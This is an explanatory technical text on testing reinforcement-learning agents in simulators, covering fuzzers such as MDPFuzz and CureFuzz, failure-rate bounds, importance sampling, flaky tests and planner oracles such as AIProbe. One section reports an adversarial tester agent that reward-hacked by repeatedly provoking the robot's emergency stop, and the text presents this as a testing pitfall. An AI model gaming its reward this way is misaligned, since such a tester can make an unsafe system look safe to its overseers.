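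The two uses also need different measures of success. In another experiment, PPO reached a good score and then got steadily worse over 50 million steps. Someone solving the simulator can save the best policy and ignore the decline, while someone studying deployment has to count the decline as a failure. The same applies to tuning. Researchers often try many settings of an algorithm in fresh copies of a simulator and keep only the best, but in a real plant the discarded runs would have had consequences too.

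One objection that Vandergrift and colleagues answer is that the purpose of a simulator is always clear from the context. They give the example of Dreamer, a program that learned to play Minecraft. Dreamer learns its own model of the game for planning. If the aim were only to solve Minecraft, it wouldn't need this model, because it could plan with the game itself. But Dreamer also trains on 64 copies of the game, which is impossible in deployment.

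Another objection is that researchers should get results quickly in simulation and deal with differences from the real world later. The reply is that this is acceptable as long as researchers state which results depend on the simulator. Some readers may also find it obvious that learning is harder in the real world. Better algorithms can reduce many of these difficulties, but no algorithm can create a second copy of the world. On this view, exploiting a simulator is not always bad practice either, since solving simulators has produced new strategies in games such as Go.

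Vandergrift and colleagues treat a real robot's request to be put back by a person as an ordinary action in the environment, so the experiment has to count the time and effort of putting it back.

They set aside the common case in which an agent learns in a realistic simulator and then works in the real world, but their distinction still helps decide what an oracle planner may use. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the warehouse robot could have reached the storage area safely. The planner may restore states, run thousands of copies and crash any number of times, because none of this is part of its answer. In a deterministic simulator, the answer is a list of moves that the robot could carry out in one forward run.

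If outcomes are random, a fixed list of actions may not be enough. The planner may have to query the simulator again before every move, as sparse sampling does. Mhammedi and colleagues call such a policy "non-executable", and a robot without an onboard simulator could not follow it. A planner that also restores the random seed may even be able to predict when a wheel will slip, which makes the comparison with the robot unfair.

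The planner is also the wrong standard for judging how quickly a warehouse robot should learn a new route on the job. At one move per second, the 24.3 million simulator calls in the sparse-sampling example would take a real robot 281 days. A fairer comparison would be another learning agent that has one copy of the warehouse, cannot reset it, and has every collision counted. When Mehta and colleagues label a failure an agent error, they establish only that a safe plan existed in the simulator, and the robot may not have had enough experience to find it.

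## Running the agent in simulation to find and count failures

A planner can explain a failure only after it has happened, so testers first run the agent alone to look for failures. This requires little access to the simulator. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that testers can set the start state and the random seed.

### One test run

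Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define a test case as a pair x = (s₀, key). Here s₀ is the state in which the run starts, and the key is the random seed. A test run of the warehouse robot has five steps:

1. The tester chooses a configuration, such as a pallet in the second aisle and a floor friction of 0.5. The tester also chooses a start state, such as the robot at the counter with a full battery.
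2. The tester sets the seed, which decides, for instance, when a wheel will slip.
3. The policy chooses actions until the robot delivers the package, breaks a safety rule or runs out of time.
4. The simulator records the trajectory, which is the full list of states, actions and rewards in order.
5. A failure criterion, usually a short program, takes the trajectory and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure.

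Betten and colleagues write the whole procedure as a test oracle:

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

The function exec runs policy π on test case x and produces the trajectory, and TC is the failure criterion.

Choosing the start state can take some programming. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) reports that most simulators for reinforcement learning do not let the tester define the initial conditions. Simulators usually offer a "reset" command, which starts a new run, and a "step" command, which carries out one action. The paper's tool attaches the tester's own code to both commands, so a test can start a simulated spacecraft with little fuel or distort its altitude reading during the descent.

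Some policies choose their actions partly at random, so fixing the simulator's seed does not make a run repeatable. Betten and colleagues solve this by always taking the policy's most likely action. The run then repeats exactly, but the test misses the policy's less likely actions. If the policy turns the robot towards a wet patch 10% of the time, for example, that turn never appears in the test. A tester who wants to keep such behaviour can seed the policy's random choices instead.

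The failure criterion also needs to separate safety from task completion, because a robot can deliver its package and still hit someone on the way. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the two separately in *EAST*. They ran two policies on six robot manipulation tasks and introduced faults, such as delayed arm commands or changed friction on an object. Of 1,600 runs with a fault, 699 broke at least one safety rule. Another 370 failed the task without breaking any safety rule, so counting every failed task as unsafe would have mislabeled those runs.

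The opposite case was also common. In a separate experiment, 281 of 1,661 valid runs with a fault completed the task but broke a safety rule. In one of them, the robot released an object too far from its target. The rule counted any release more than 5 cm off horizontally as a violation, although an error of that size may matter for a glass of acid but hardly for an empty box. The number of violations therefore depends partly on where the researchers set such limits.

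### Random sampling and fuzzing

The simplest way to generate test cases is to draw configurations, start states and seeds at random. This works well if failures are common. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, tested a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft from four million evenly spaced starting conditions, and it failed in about 0.5% of them. At that rate, 5,000 random runs would produce about 25 failures. But if a policy fails once in a million runs, 5,000 runs will almost certainly produce none.

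Fuzzing tries to find failures sooner by making small changes to earlier test cases, a technique that software testers have long used to crash ordinary programs. Pang and colleagues applied it to policies in 2022 with a tool called MDPFuzz, which starts from a pool of random start states and computes two numbers for each. Sensitivity measures how much the total reward changes when the start state s changes slightly:

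sensitivity(s) = |reward(s + Δs) − reward(s)|

The other number, d, estimates how likely the run's sequence of states was, judging by earlier runs:

d = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Each p is a probability density, which MDPFuzz estimates by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the states of earlier runs. A low d means that the run passed through unfamiliar states. MDPFuzz then repeats four steps:

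1. Pick a start state from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
2. Change it slightly, for example by moving a car, and run the policy from there.
3. If the run ends in a crash, save the changed start state as a failure.
4. If it does not, add the changed start state to the pool, provided that the run earned less reward than the original or that d is below a set threshold.

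Keeping low-reward cases should lead the search towards failures, and keeping cases with a low d should lead it to new kinds of behaviour. Testers call the latter coverage guidance. Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures with coverage guidance than without it.

Mazouni and Gotlieb could not confirm this. They found serious bugs in the original program. For instance, in a game where several agents must avoid each other, the program filled the pool with the final states of runs instead of their start states. After they fixed the bugs, the fuzzer without coverage guidance found more failures than MDPFuzz in the same amount of time on three of the four original tasks. Much of the difference arose because MDPFuzz spent time calculating d, which left less time for running tests.

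They then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks, so that speed no longer mattered. The simpler fuzzer still found at least as many failures on every task. It found 175% more failures on ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from collisions, and 33% more on driving in CARLA. None of the 20 combinations they tried of MDPFuzz's main settings justified its extra calculation.

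Fuzzing itself did help, since both fuzzers beat random sampling on six of the seven tasks. On the spacecraft task, which had the rarest failures, all three methods found about the same number. Mazouni and Gotlieb had expected the fuzzers to do better there because the failures were clustered in parts of the range of starting conditions.

He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, developed a fuzzer called CureFuzz that measures novelty more cheaply. They first presented it in April 2024, a few months before the replication of MDPFuzz appeared. CureFuzz uses two small neural networks with the same structure. One, T, has random weights that never change. CureFuzz trains the other, P, to reproduce the output of T on the states that occur during testing. For each state it computes the remaining error:

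E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

The error is small for states similar to those P was trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. The novelty of a run is the average error over its states.

CureFuzz first collects start states at random, for two hours on most tasks, and then fuzzes for 12 hours. It gives each start state a score:

score = e^(−αr) + e^(βn) + γc

Here r is the total reward, n is the novelty, and c is how far the end of the run moves when the start state is changed very slightly. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each part. CureFuzz picks start states in proportion to their scores, changes them slightly, and discards any that are impossible or begin with a collision. If a run crashes, CureFuzz saves its start state. Otherwise it keeps the start state for further changes if the run was novel enough or earned less reward than the run from the original state.

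The table shows the average number of crashes that each method found in 12 hours. G-Model is an earlier method that uses a model to generate varied scenarios. To count distinct types of crash, He, Yang and colleagues divided the possible situations into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one crash. The table gives the result for their finest grid.

| Agent under test | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | Distinct types, CureFuzz |
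|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driver, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 89 |
| CARLA driver, imitation of an expert | 86 | 113 | 181 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 17 |
| Cooperative navigation game | 52 | 185 | 85 | 85 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | not measured with a grid |

CureFuzz found the most crashes for four of the five agents. These figures leave out the simpler fuzzer that did better than MDPFuzz in the replication, so they do not show how much of CureFuzz's lead comes from its novelty measure. CureFuzz also needs far less computing per case than MDPFuzz, so it can run more cases in the 12 hours each is given.

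The 268 aircraft collisions fall into 17 types, so a high failure count may reflect a few problems found many times. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues argue that testers should look for varied failures instead of as many as possible. Their method divides behaviour into a grid, for example by how a run unfolds, and keeps the run with the lowest reward in each cell. Failures are still useful for repair even when many are similar. He, Yang and colleagues retrained agents on the crashes they had found, and when they ran CureFuzz again, it found 73% fewer crashes.

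### Training a tester to provoke failures

A tester can also be a reinforcement learning agent that is rewarded for causing unsafe situations. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, used one to test a mobile robot that carries parts around a factory. At each step, the agent chose a simulated worker's walking speed and turning rate. The robot itself used a conventional controller that predicted the worker's movements, and had laser scanners that triggered an emergency stop.

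The worker received between 100 and 200 points for colliding with the moving robot. At every step in which the robot was moving, the worker also received e^(−d) points, where d is the distance between them in metres. This second reward, which was larger when the worker was closer to the robot, was meant to guide the learning before any collision occurred.

The worker learned to exploit this reward. It walked in front of the robot until the scanner stopped it, moved away so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out. At a distance of one metre, the worker earns about 0.37 points per step, so without discounting, 270 such steps earn as much as a slow collision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this kind of behaviour reward hacking.

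Huck and colleagues then changed the reward so that the worker received a single reward at the end of each run, equal to the highest risk score in that run. They found no reward hacking after this change, and average computing time fell by 19% to 61%, depending on the setup. With the new reward, the worker caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19 with the old reward.

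Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into nine types, by features such as direction and speed, and random movement found nearly as many types as either trained worker. Training mostly produced more collisions of each type. The study covers only one robot, but its main problem could arise in any test of this kind. A tester that earns its reward without causing failures can make an unsafe system look safe.

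A tester can also earn reward by finding failures that would hardly ever happen. Adaptive stress testing (Lee et al., 2020) instead favors likely failures. The tester chooses the chance events in the simulator, such as sensor errors. Its reward for each event is the logarithm of the event's probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of events that causes a failure earns the highest total reward.

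Suppose the warehouse robot crashes if a wheel slips three times in a row, and each slip has a probability of 0.01, so the sequence has a probability of one in a million. If the robot also crashes after two sensor errors with a probability of 0.1 each, the tester should prefer the sensor errors, which occur together in one run out of 100. Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the likeliest ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close. In one version of the method, the tester needs to control only the simulator's random number generator.

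### Estimating how often failures happen

The counts so far depend on how each method searches, so they are not failure rates. The three methods in the table above tested the same BipedalWalker policy, yet they found 126, 281 and 658 crashes. To estimate how often a policy fails, the tester has to draw test cases at random, with each situation as likely to come up as it is in use.

Suppose the tester does this and sees no failures in N runs. If the true probability of failure is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

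(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/N

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 0.3% of simulated runs. Getting that bound below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. In a deterministic simulator, 1,000 runs from the same start state with the same seed count as only one run.

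If failures do occur, the tester can estimate the rate by dividing the number of failures by N. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically is from the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/N). Divided by p, this gives the relative error:

relative error ≈ 1/√(pN)

For a relative error of 10%, pN must be 100, which means the tester needs about 100 failures. If the robot fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs. At one second per run, one computer would need more than three years. The estimate would then have about a two-in-three chance of being within 10% of the true rate. Raising that chance to 95% takes almost four times as many runs.

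### Testing rare situations more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let D(x) be the probability of test case x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the test. The tester draws N cases from Q and computes:

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

F(xᵢ) is 1 if the agent fails in case xᵢ and 0 if it does not. If a case appears 500 times as often in the test as in normal use, each failure in it counts for 1/500. On average the estimate equals the true failure rate, because Q(x) cancels:

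Σ Q(x) × F(x) × D(x)/Q(x) = Σ D(x) × F(x) = p

This holds only if Q assigns nonzero probability to every situation in which the agent can fail. If Q leaves one out, the estimate will be too low, and the error won't be visible in the results.

Suppose the warehouse floor is wet in one run out of 1,000, and the robot crashes in one out of 1,000 runs on a wet floor and never on a dry one. Overall, it crashes in one run in a million. If the tester makes the floor wet in half of all test runs, one run in 2,000 ends in a crash, so 200,000 runs give the 100 failures needed for a 10% error. Ordinary sampling would take 100 million runs, 500 times as many.

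But the 500-fold gain is real only if the tester already has a good idea of where the agent fails, which here means knowing that dry floors are safe. Half of the 200,000 runs took place on a dry floor. By the 3/N rule, they show only that the robot crashes in fewer than 3 out of 100,000 such runs, a bound 30 times the estimated overall rate. A single crash on a dry floor would have a weight of almost 2 instead of 0.002, and would raise the estimate from one in a million to about 11 in a million.

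*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) proposes using failures from earlier in an agent's training to decide where to test the finished agent. Earlier versions fail more often, so the researchers trained a neural network on their failures to predict which situations are dangerous. They then concentrated their tests of the finished agent on those situations. In simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid robot, this found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than random sampling. The speedup depends on the finished agent still having trouble in the situations where its earlier versions failed.

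In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around the vehicle under test. They left uneventful driving out of the training data so that the cars learned only from critical moments. They report that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. As in the warehouse, the correction needs D(x), here a model of how often real drivers make each manoeuvre. If the model makes sudden braking ten times too rare, failures caused by sudden braking will count for a tenth of what they should.

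### Runs that do not repeat

All these methods are easier to use if a test case always gives the same result, but sometimes the result varies even with the same seed. Testers call a test flaky if it passes on some repeats and fails on others.

Rounding can make repeated runs of the same simulation differ. Computers store most numbers to about 16 digits or fewer, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A physics engine that sums contact forces on many processors at once may add them in a different order each time. A walking robot can amplify this tiny difference. If it doubled every tenth of a second, it would grow from a quadrillionth of a centimetre to about a centimetre in five seconds, which could be enough to make a foot miss a step.

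Timing is another cause of variation between runs. Many driving simulators use game engines, which calculate movement and draw images in parallel. If the driving software takes slightly longer to respond on one run, its command may take effect one step later. At 20 m/s with 50-millisecond steps, that delay makes the car start braking one metre further on. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) names scheduling and randomness as sources of this variation, and reports significant differences between repeated runs in CARLA with identical starting conditions and events.

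The system under test can also cause results to vary between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that uses a randomised search to assign lifts, so its answers may vary even when the simulator repeats perfectly. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) found that many failures of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo is not deterministic.

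Studies differ widely on how often simulated driving tests are flaky, meaning that they give different results when repeated. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that about one-third of scenarios in the CARLA simulator were flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). In a study of both CARLA and another simulator, MetaDrive, Osikowicz and colleagues found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios were flaky.

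The share of flaky tests does not determine how many repeats a tester needs, because that depends on how often each flaky test fails. If a scenario fails with probability q each time, the chance that m repeats all agree is:

q^m + (1 − q)^m

If a scenario's chance of failing on each run, q, is one half, six repeats all give the same result only about 3% of the time. If q is one in ten, the tester needs 29 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The 3/N rule gives about the same answer: after 30 passes in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that the scenario fails less than 10% of the time. In a benchmark where over 40% of scenarios may be flaky, one run per scenario is not enough to tell which scenarios the agent can handle.

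However, repeating runs is an inefficient way to estimate the overall failure rate. With 3,000 runs, a tester learns more from 3,000 different situations than from 100 situations repeated 30 times each, because new situations show how both the situation and chance affect the result. Repeats are useful for confirming a particular failure before someone investigates its cause. They are also useful in fuzzing, where one unlucky run can misdirect the search. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that flaky tests can significantly change the results of randomised test searches.

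Some variation is avoidable. Mehta and colleagues could not use their planner on BipedalWalker because its results varied, but Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the game's random settings so each start state always gave the same result. They knew of no way to do this completely in CARLA, where other cars choose their direction at random when they enter a junction.

Engineers who write their own simulator have more control over how it runs. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes one for spacecraft that runs all its programs in a fixed order and generates all noise from one seed. At the end of each simulation, the engineers drew one more number from the random number generator. If two runs ended with the same number, they had probably used the same random values in the same order. The engineers also compared the output files to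 check that the results matched.

A repeated run may not need to match the original in every detail. Tian and colleagues repeated all 1,600 of their runs with a fault and compared only the behaviour relevant to safety, which matched every time. They also repeated eight selected cases ten times each with a new seed for the policy, and this behaviour matched the originals in all 80 runs. Eight cases are too few to show that the policies' random choices never affect this behaviour.

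Another approach is to run each test in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searches for tests that fail in two simulators at once, on the reasoning that a failure is less likely to be flaky if it occurs in both. This at least doubles the number of runs and can discard real failures. If only one simulator limits tyre grip, a car that takes a bend too fast will crash in that simulator and pass in the other, so the search will discard the crash as unreliable.

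## Using a planner to tell agent errors from impossible tasks

Fuzzers such as MDPFuzz and CureFuzz count every crash as the agent's error. But in some test cases the agent cannot avoid crashing, such as when a robot starts at full speed half a metre from a pallet. Steinmetz and colleagues argue that a policy is not to blame for a failure that no policy could have avoided, and their definition of a bug excludes such failures.

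### When a failure counts as a bug

A state s is a bug if V^π(s) differs from V*(s), and the tester decides what the value measures. Steinmetz and colleagues describe three options:

- Cost: V^π(s) is the total cost of the actions π takes from s to the goal, or infinity if it never gets there.
- Reaching the goal: V^π(s) is 1 if π reaches the goal from s and 0 if it does not.
- Avoiding a failure: V^π(s) is 1 if the run from s avoids a specified failure and 0 if it does not.

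With the last option, a bug is an avoidable failure, meaning a state where V^π(s) = 0 and V*(s) = 1. According to Steinmetz and colleagues, earlier testing methods checked only whether V^π(s) = 0. The tested value can also differ from the one used in training. For example, a self-driving car may never achieve the shortest possible travel times, but its makers can still require it to prevent every avoidable crash.

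A bug in this sense is a state from which something goes wrong later, even though the policy's first action there may be good. Looking only for individual wrong decisions can miss a broken policy. Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the storage area in one move from either of two junctions, A and B, but the policy drives to B from A and to A from B. If only reaching the goal matters, neither decision is wrong on its own, because the robot can still deliver from the other junction. Together, though, they keep it driving back and forth forever. Both junctions count as bugs under the definition, since V^π = 0 and V* = 1 at each. Working out which decisions to change is a separate problem, which Steinmetz and colleagues leave to later work.

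### Only a better solution confirms a bug

Optimal planning is often too slow to find V*(s), so planning researchers have developed many ways to bound it from above or below. For costs, where lower is better, an optimistic bound h(s) is never above the optimal cost, and a pessimistic bound H(s) is never below it. For example, the straight-line distance to the storage area is an optimistic bound on how far the robot has to drive, and the length of any route that works is a pessimistic bound.

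Steinmetz and colleagues asked whether such bounds could confirm a bug without anyone finding a better solution than the policy's own. They proved that they cannot. If the planner has found a plan that costs less than the policy's, then:

V*(s) ≤ H(s) < V^π(s)

Subtracting each part from V^π(s) gives:

V^π(s) − V*(s) ≥ V^π(s) − H(s) > 0

Suppose the policy's route costs 12, the planner finds one that costs 9, and the optimal route costs 7. The planner's route shows that the gap is at least 12 − 9 = 3. The true gap is 12 − 7 = 5, but the tester does not need to know that to be sure s is a bug.

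If the planner's best route costs 14 and the optimistic bound is 6, the optimal cost is between 6 and 12, since the policy achieves 12. If the optimal cost is 12, the policy is optimal and there is no bug. The policy could be optimal whenever H(s) ≥ V^π(s), because V*(s) = V^π(s) is then consistent with both bounds. Raising the optimistic bound from 6 to 7 reduces the largest possible gap between the policy's cost and the optimal cost from 6 to 5, but the gap could still be zero.

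Comparing s with a similar state s₀ might seem to offer a way around this. Suppose the policy's cost is 5 from s₀ and 12 from s. If the optimal cost rises by less than 7 between the two states, the policy must be doing something wrong at s. Given lower and upper bounds h and H on the optimal cost, the optimal cost can differ between the states by at most the larger of |h(s) − H(s₀)| and |H(s) − h(s₀)|. If the bounds are 4 and 5 at s₀, and 6 and 9 at s, these differences are 1 and 5. The policy's cost rose by 7, which is more than 5, so s is a bug.

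But the planner's route of cost 9 had already confirmed this. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that the comparison never confirms a bug that a better plan has not confirmed already. If no better plan is known, then V^π(s) ≤ H(s). The policy's cost from s₀ is also at least h(s₀), since no policy can beat an optimistic bound. Together these give:

V^π(s) − V^π(s₀) ≤ H(s) − h(s₀)

The rise in the policy's cost is then always within the permitted limit. In the example, if the planner's best route from s cost 12 instead of 9, the limit would be 12 − 4 = 8, and a rise of 7 would prove nothing. The same is true of the reverse comparison, where the optimal cost falls by more than the policy's cost does.

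An optimistic bound can show that a task is impossible. When the value is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, an optimistic bound of 0 means that no policy can reach the goal from s. Planning researchers call such a state a dead end. If a quick check shows that pallets block every aisle, the robot's failure is an environment error, and the tester doesn't need to search for a route. A failure stays unexplained until the tester either finds a plan, which proves an agent error, or proves that no plan exists, which proves an environment error.

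### How many bugs a cheap oracle catches

Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural network policies, called ASNets, trained to solve planning problems in ten domains, such as stacking blocks and transporting packages. They generated up to 200 test states per problem by random walks from states they already had. Their Lookahead oracle, which uses little compute, searches up to two actions ahead from a state where the policy fails, then runs the policy from each state it reaches. If the policy succeeds from any of these states, the original failure was avoidable.

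Lookahead was compared with a perfect oracle. In seven domains, the effects of every action can be undone, so a plan always exists and every failure is a bug. In each of the other three, a program written for that domain decides whether a state can be solved. The last column of the table is the second percentage divided by the first.

| Domain | Failures that were avoidable | Failures Lookahead proved avoidable | Share of bugs caught |
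|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 100% | 97.8% | 98% |
| Storage | 100% | 88.5% | 89% |
| Satellite | 100% | 88.2% | 88% |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 65.3% | 65% |
| Matching Blocksworld | 1.1% | 0.5% | about 45% |
| Scanalyzer | 100% | 40.7% | 41% |
| VisitAll | 100% | 19.8% | 20% |
| Floortile | 4.6% | 0.7% | about 15% |
| Spanner | 0% | 0% | no bugs to catch |
| Gripper | no failures | no failures | no bugs to catch |

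Lookahead can prove that a failure was avoidable only if changing one or two actions lets the policy recover. Such a change was usually enough in Transport but rarely in VisitAll, where lookahead missed four out of five avoidable failures.

In Floortile, Matching Blocksworld and Spanner, at least 95% of the failures were unavoidable. A tester who only counted failures would have wrongly blamed the policy for nearly all of them. These percentages don't estimate how often failures are unavoidable in normal use, because the random walks can lead into dead ends that the policy would never enter on its own. The walks skipped actions when a quick check showed that the result was hopeless, but the check missed many dead ends.

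There was no perfect oracle for plan cost because optimal planning was infeasible in most of the domains. In Gripper, the policy reached the goal from every test state, but Aras, a program that improves existing plans, found a lower-cost plan for 90.1% of them. Lookahead found one for 15.2%. In Blocksworld, the figures were 49.0% for Lookahead and 20.1% for Aras. Each percentage is a lower bound on how often the policy's plans were suboptimal, since the number of cases that both programs missed is unknown.

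### AIProbe step by step

AIProbe, a tool by Anand, Mehta and colleagues, applies the goal-reaching test to agents in simulators. It first generates configurations with Latin hypercube sampling. For n tests, this method divides each feature's range into n equal intervals and uses each interval exactly once. In five tests of the warehouse, one would have a friction between 0 and 0.2, one between 0.2 and 0.4, and so on. A pallet's positions along the aisle would be spread out in the same way. With ordinary random sampling, three of the five tests might have nearly the same friction.

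The method spreads tests across the range of each feature, but not across the combinations of features. Five tests cover only 5 of the 25 combinations of friction and pallet position, so they can easily miss a failure that requires both a slippery floor and a pallet at the far end. Five features with 100 intervals each have 10 billion combinations, and 10,000 tests cover at most one in a million of them.

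Each configuration comes with a task, which consists of a start state and a goal state. To solve it, AIProbe first estimates how far apart the two states are. It converts each feature of a state to a bin number and adds up the differences. Anand and colleagues give an example in which one feature has to go from bin 100 to bin 41 and another from bin 72 to bin 7:

|100 − 41| + |72 − 7| = 59 + 65 = 124

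Many planners use an estimate of this kind, called a heuristic, to decide which state to explore next. AIProbe uses it to decide how many actions to try at once. In this example it generates random sequences of 124 actions each. The search then works as follows:

1. It runs one of the sequences in the simulator and looks at the resulting state.
2. If this is the goal, the search ends with a plan.
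3. If it is an unsafe state, the search goes back to the previous state and tries other sequences from there.
4. Otherwise it estimates the distance again and generates new sequences of that length.
5. It gives up on a branch when it reaches a set depth. Going back also counts towards this depth.

As printed, the algorithm checks for unsafe states only at the end of each sequence. This is enough if the simulator stops at the first accident. But the cooperative navigation game in the experiments continues until the fifth collision, so a sequence could contain a collision and still end in a safe state. The program may check more often than the printed algorithm.

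If this search finds no plan, AIProbe runs a breadth-first search, which tries every action, then every sequence of two actions, then every sequence of three, and so on until it reaches the goal or finds no new states. AIProbe reports an agent error if the planner solved the task but the agent didn't, and flags the configuration as unsafe if the planner found no solution.

### A small lava grid

One of the test domains, Lava, is a grid on which a robot can turn left, turn right or move forward. Entering a lava tile ends the run in failure. In the two small grids below, S is the start, G is the goal and L is lava. The robot begins facing right.

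```
Solvable        Blocked

. L . .         . L . .
S L . G         S L . G
. . . .         . L . .
```

If the robot's model of the grid leaves out lava, the robot drives straight towards the goal in both grids and enters the lava on its first move.

In the solvable grid, the goal is three tiles away, so if each tile is one bin and distance depends only on position, the planner generates sequences of three actions. Any sequence that begins with a forward move ends in lava, and the planner goes back to the start. It might then try "turn right, forward, turn left", which takes the robot to the bottom left corner, facing right. The distance is now four, so the planner generates four actions, which with luck are "forward, forward, forward, turn left". The robot is then below the goal and facing it. One more forward move completes a plan of eight actions, so AIProbe reports an agent error.

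In the blocked grid, the robot can safely reach only the three tiles in the left column. It can face four ways on each tile, which makes 12 states. With three actions per state, a breadth-first search needs 36 simulator calls to try every action in every state. None of them leads to a safe state outside these 12, so the task is impossible and the failure is an environment error. The robot behaved identically in both grids, so the search is needed to tell the two cases apart.

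### What AIProbe found

Anand and colleagues used five domains: Lava, Flappy Bird, BipedalWalker, the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, and a cooperative navigation game in which three agents must occupy three landmarks without colliding. For each domain, they generated 10,000 configurations with tasks and repeated this with 10 and with 20 different random seeds.

They tested a standard version of each agent and three deliberately defective versions. The first lacked some information it needed, such as the heights of the pipes in Flappy Bird. The second had a faulty reward, such as one with no penalty for collisions in the navigation game. The third had both defects. The planner had up to 90 minutes per task. The table gives averages over 10 seeds.

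| Domain | Tasks solved by the planner | Tasks called impossible | Agent errors, standard | Missing information | Faulty reward | Both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |
| Navigation game | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |

In Lava, the standard agent failed 6,815 of 10,000 tasks, all of them impossible. The raw failure rate of 68% would therefore have been misleading, because none of the failures were the agent's fault. However, this agent planned its route with a correct model of the grid instead of learning by trial and error, so it could be expected to solve any task that the oracle planner could. The defective agents failed about two-thirds of the solvable tasks. Their error counts are identical, probably because both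 defects make the agent indifferent to lava, so it takes the same routes.

The defects raised the number of agent errors from 98 to several thousand in the navigation game but lowered it in ACAS Xu. Anand and colleagues explain that the defective ACAS Xu agents flew faster and covered more distance, which helped them avoid collisions. It isn't clear how they could fly faster, because the agent's five actions are four turns and an advisory that no turn is needed.

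The ACAS Xu result also shows that finding an agent error does not identify its cause. Anand and colleagues infer from a failure on a solvable task that the agent's model is inaccurate. Under the definition by Steinmetz and colleagues, such a failure shows only that another policy would have done better. The cause could be a faulty model, a bad reward or too little training, and AIProbe does not distinguish between them.

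In Flappy Bird, the planner neither solved about 7,700 tasks nor proved them impossible. The bird can either flap or do nothing at each step, so there are about 10³⁰ possible action sequences for the first 100 steps, too many to try them all. The standard agent failed about 20% of the tasks that the planner solved. That rate may not apply to the unresolved tasks, because the planner probably solved the easier ones.

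In BipedalWalker, the standard agent failed 7,880 of 10,000 tests, and each defective agent failed all 10,000. Without planner results, nobody knows how many of the terrains were passable.

### The comparison with fuzzers

Anand and colleagues also compared how many failures AIProbe, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz found in the standard agents. Since many configurations can produce the same failure, they counted unique failures separately. Each cell gives unique failures, then total failures.

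| Domain | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | AIProbe, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9 / 183 | 17 / 268 | 54 / 54 |
| Navigation game | 52 / 52 | 85 / 85 | 139 / 139 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 / 126 | 658 / 658 | 7,880 / 7,880 |
| Flappy Bird | 3,125 / 12,000 | 1,377 / 1,492 | 7,277 / 7,992 |
| Lava | 2,160 / 2,212 | 213,585 / 214,311 | 6,776 / 6,815 |

AIProbe found the most unique failures in every domain except Lava, where CureFuzz found about 30 times as many. AIProbe found the most total failures in only two domains. In their published abstract, Anand and colleagues accordingly claim an advantage only in unique errors, but in the preprint's abstract they also claim one in total errors.

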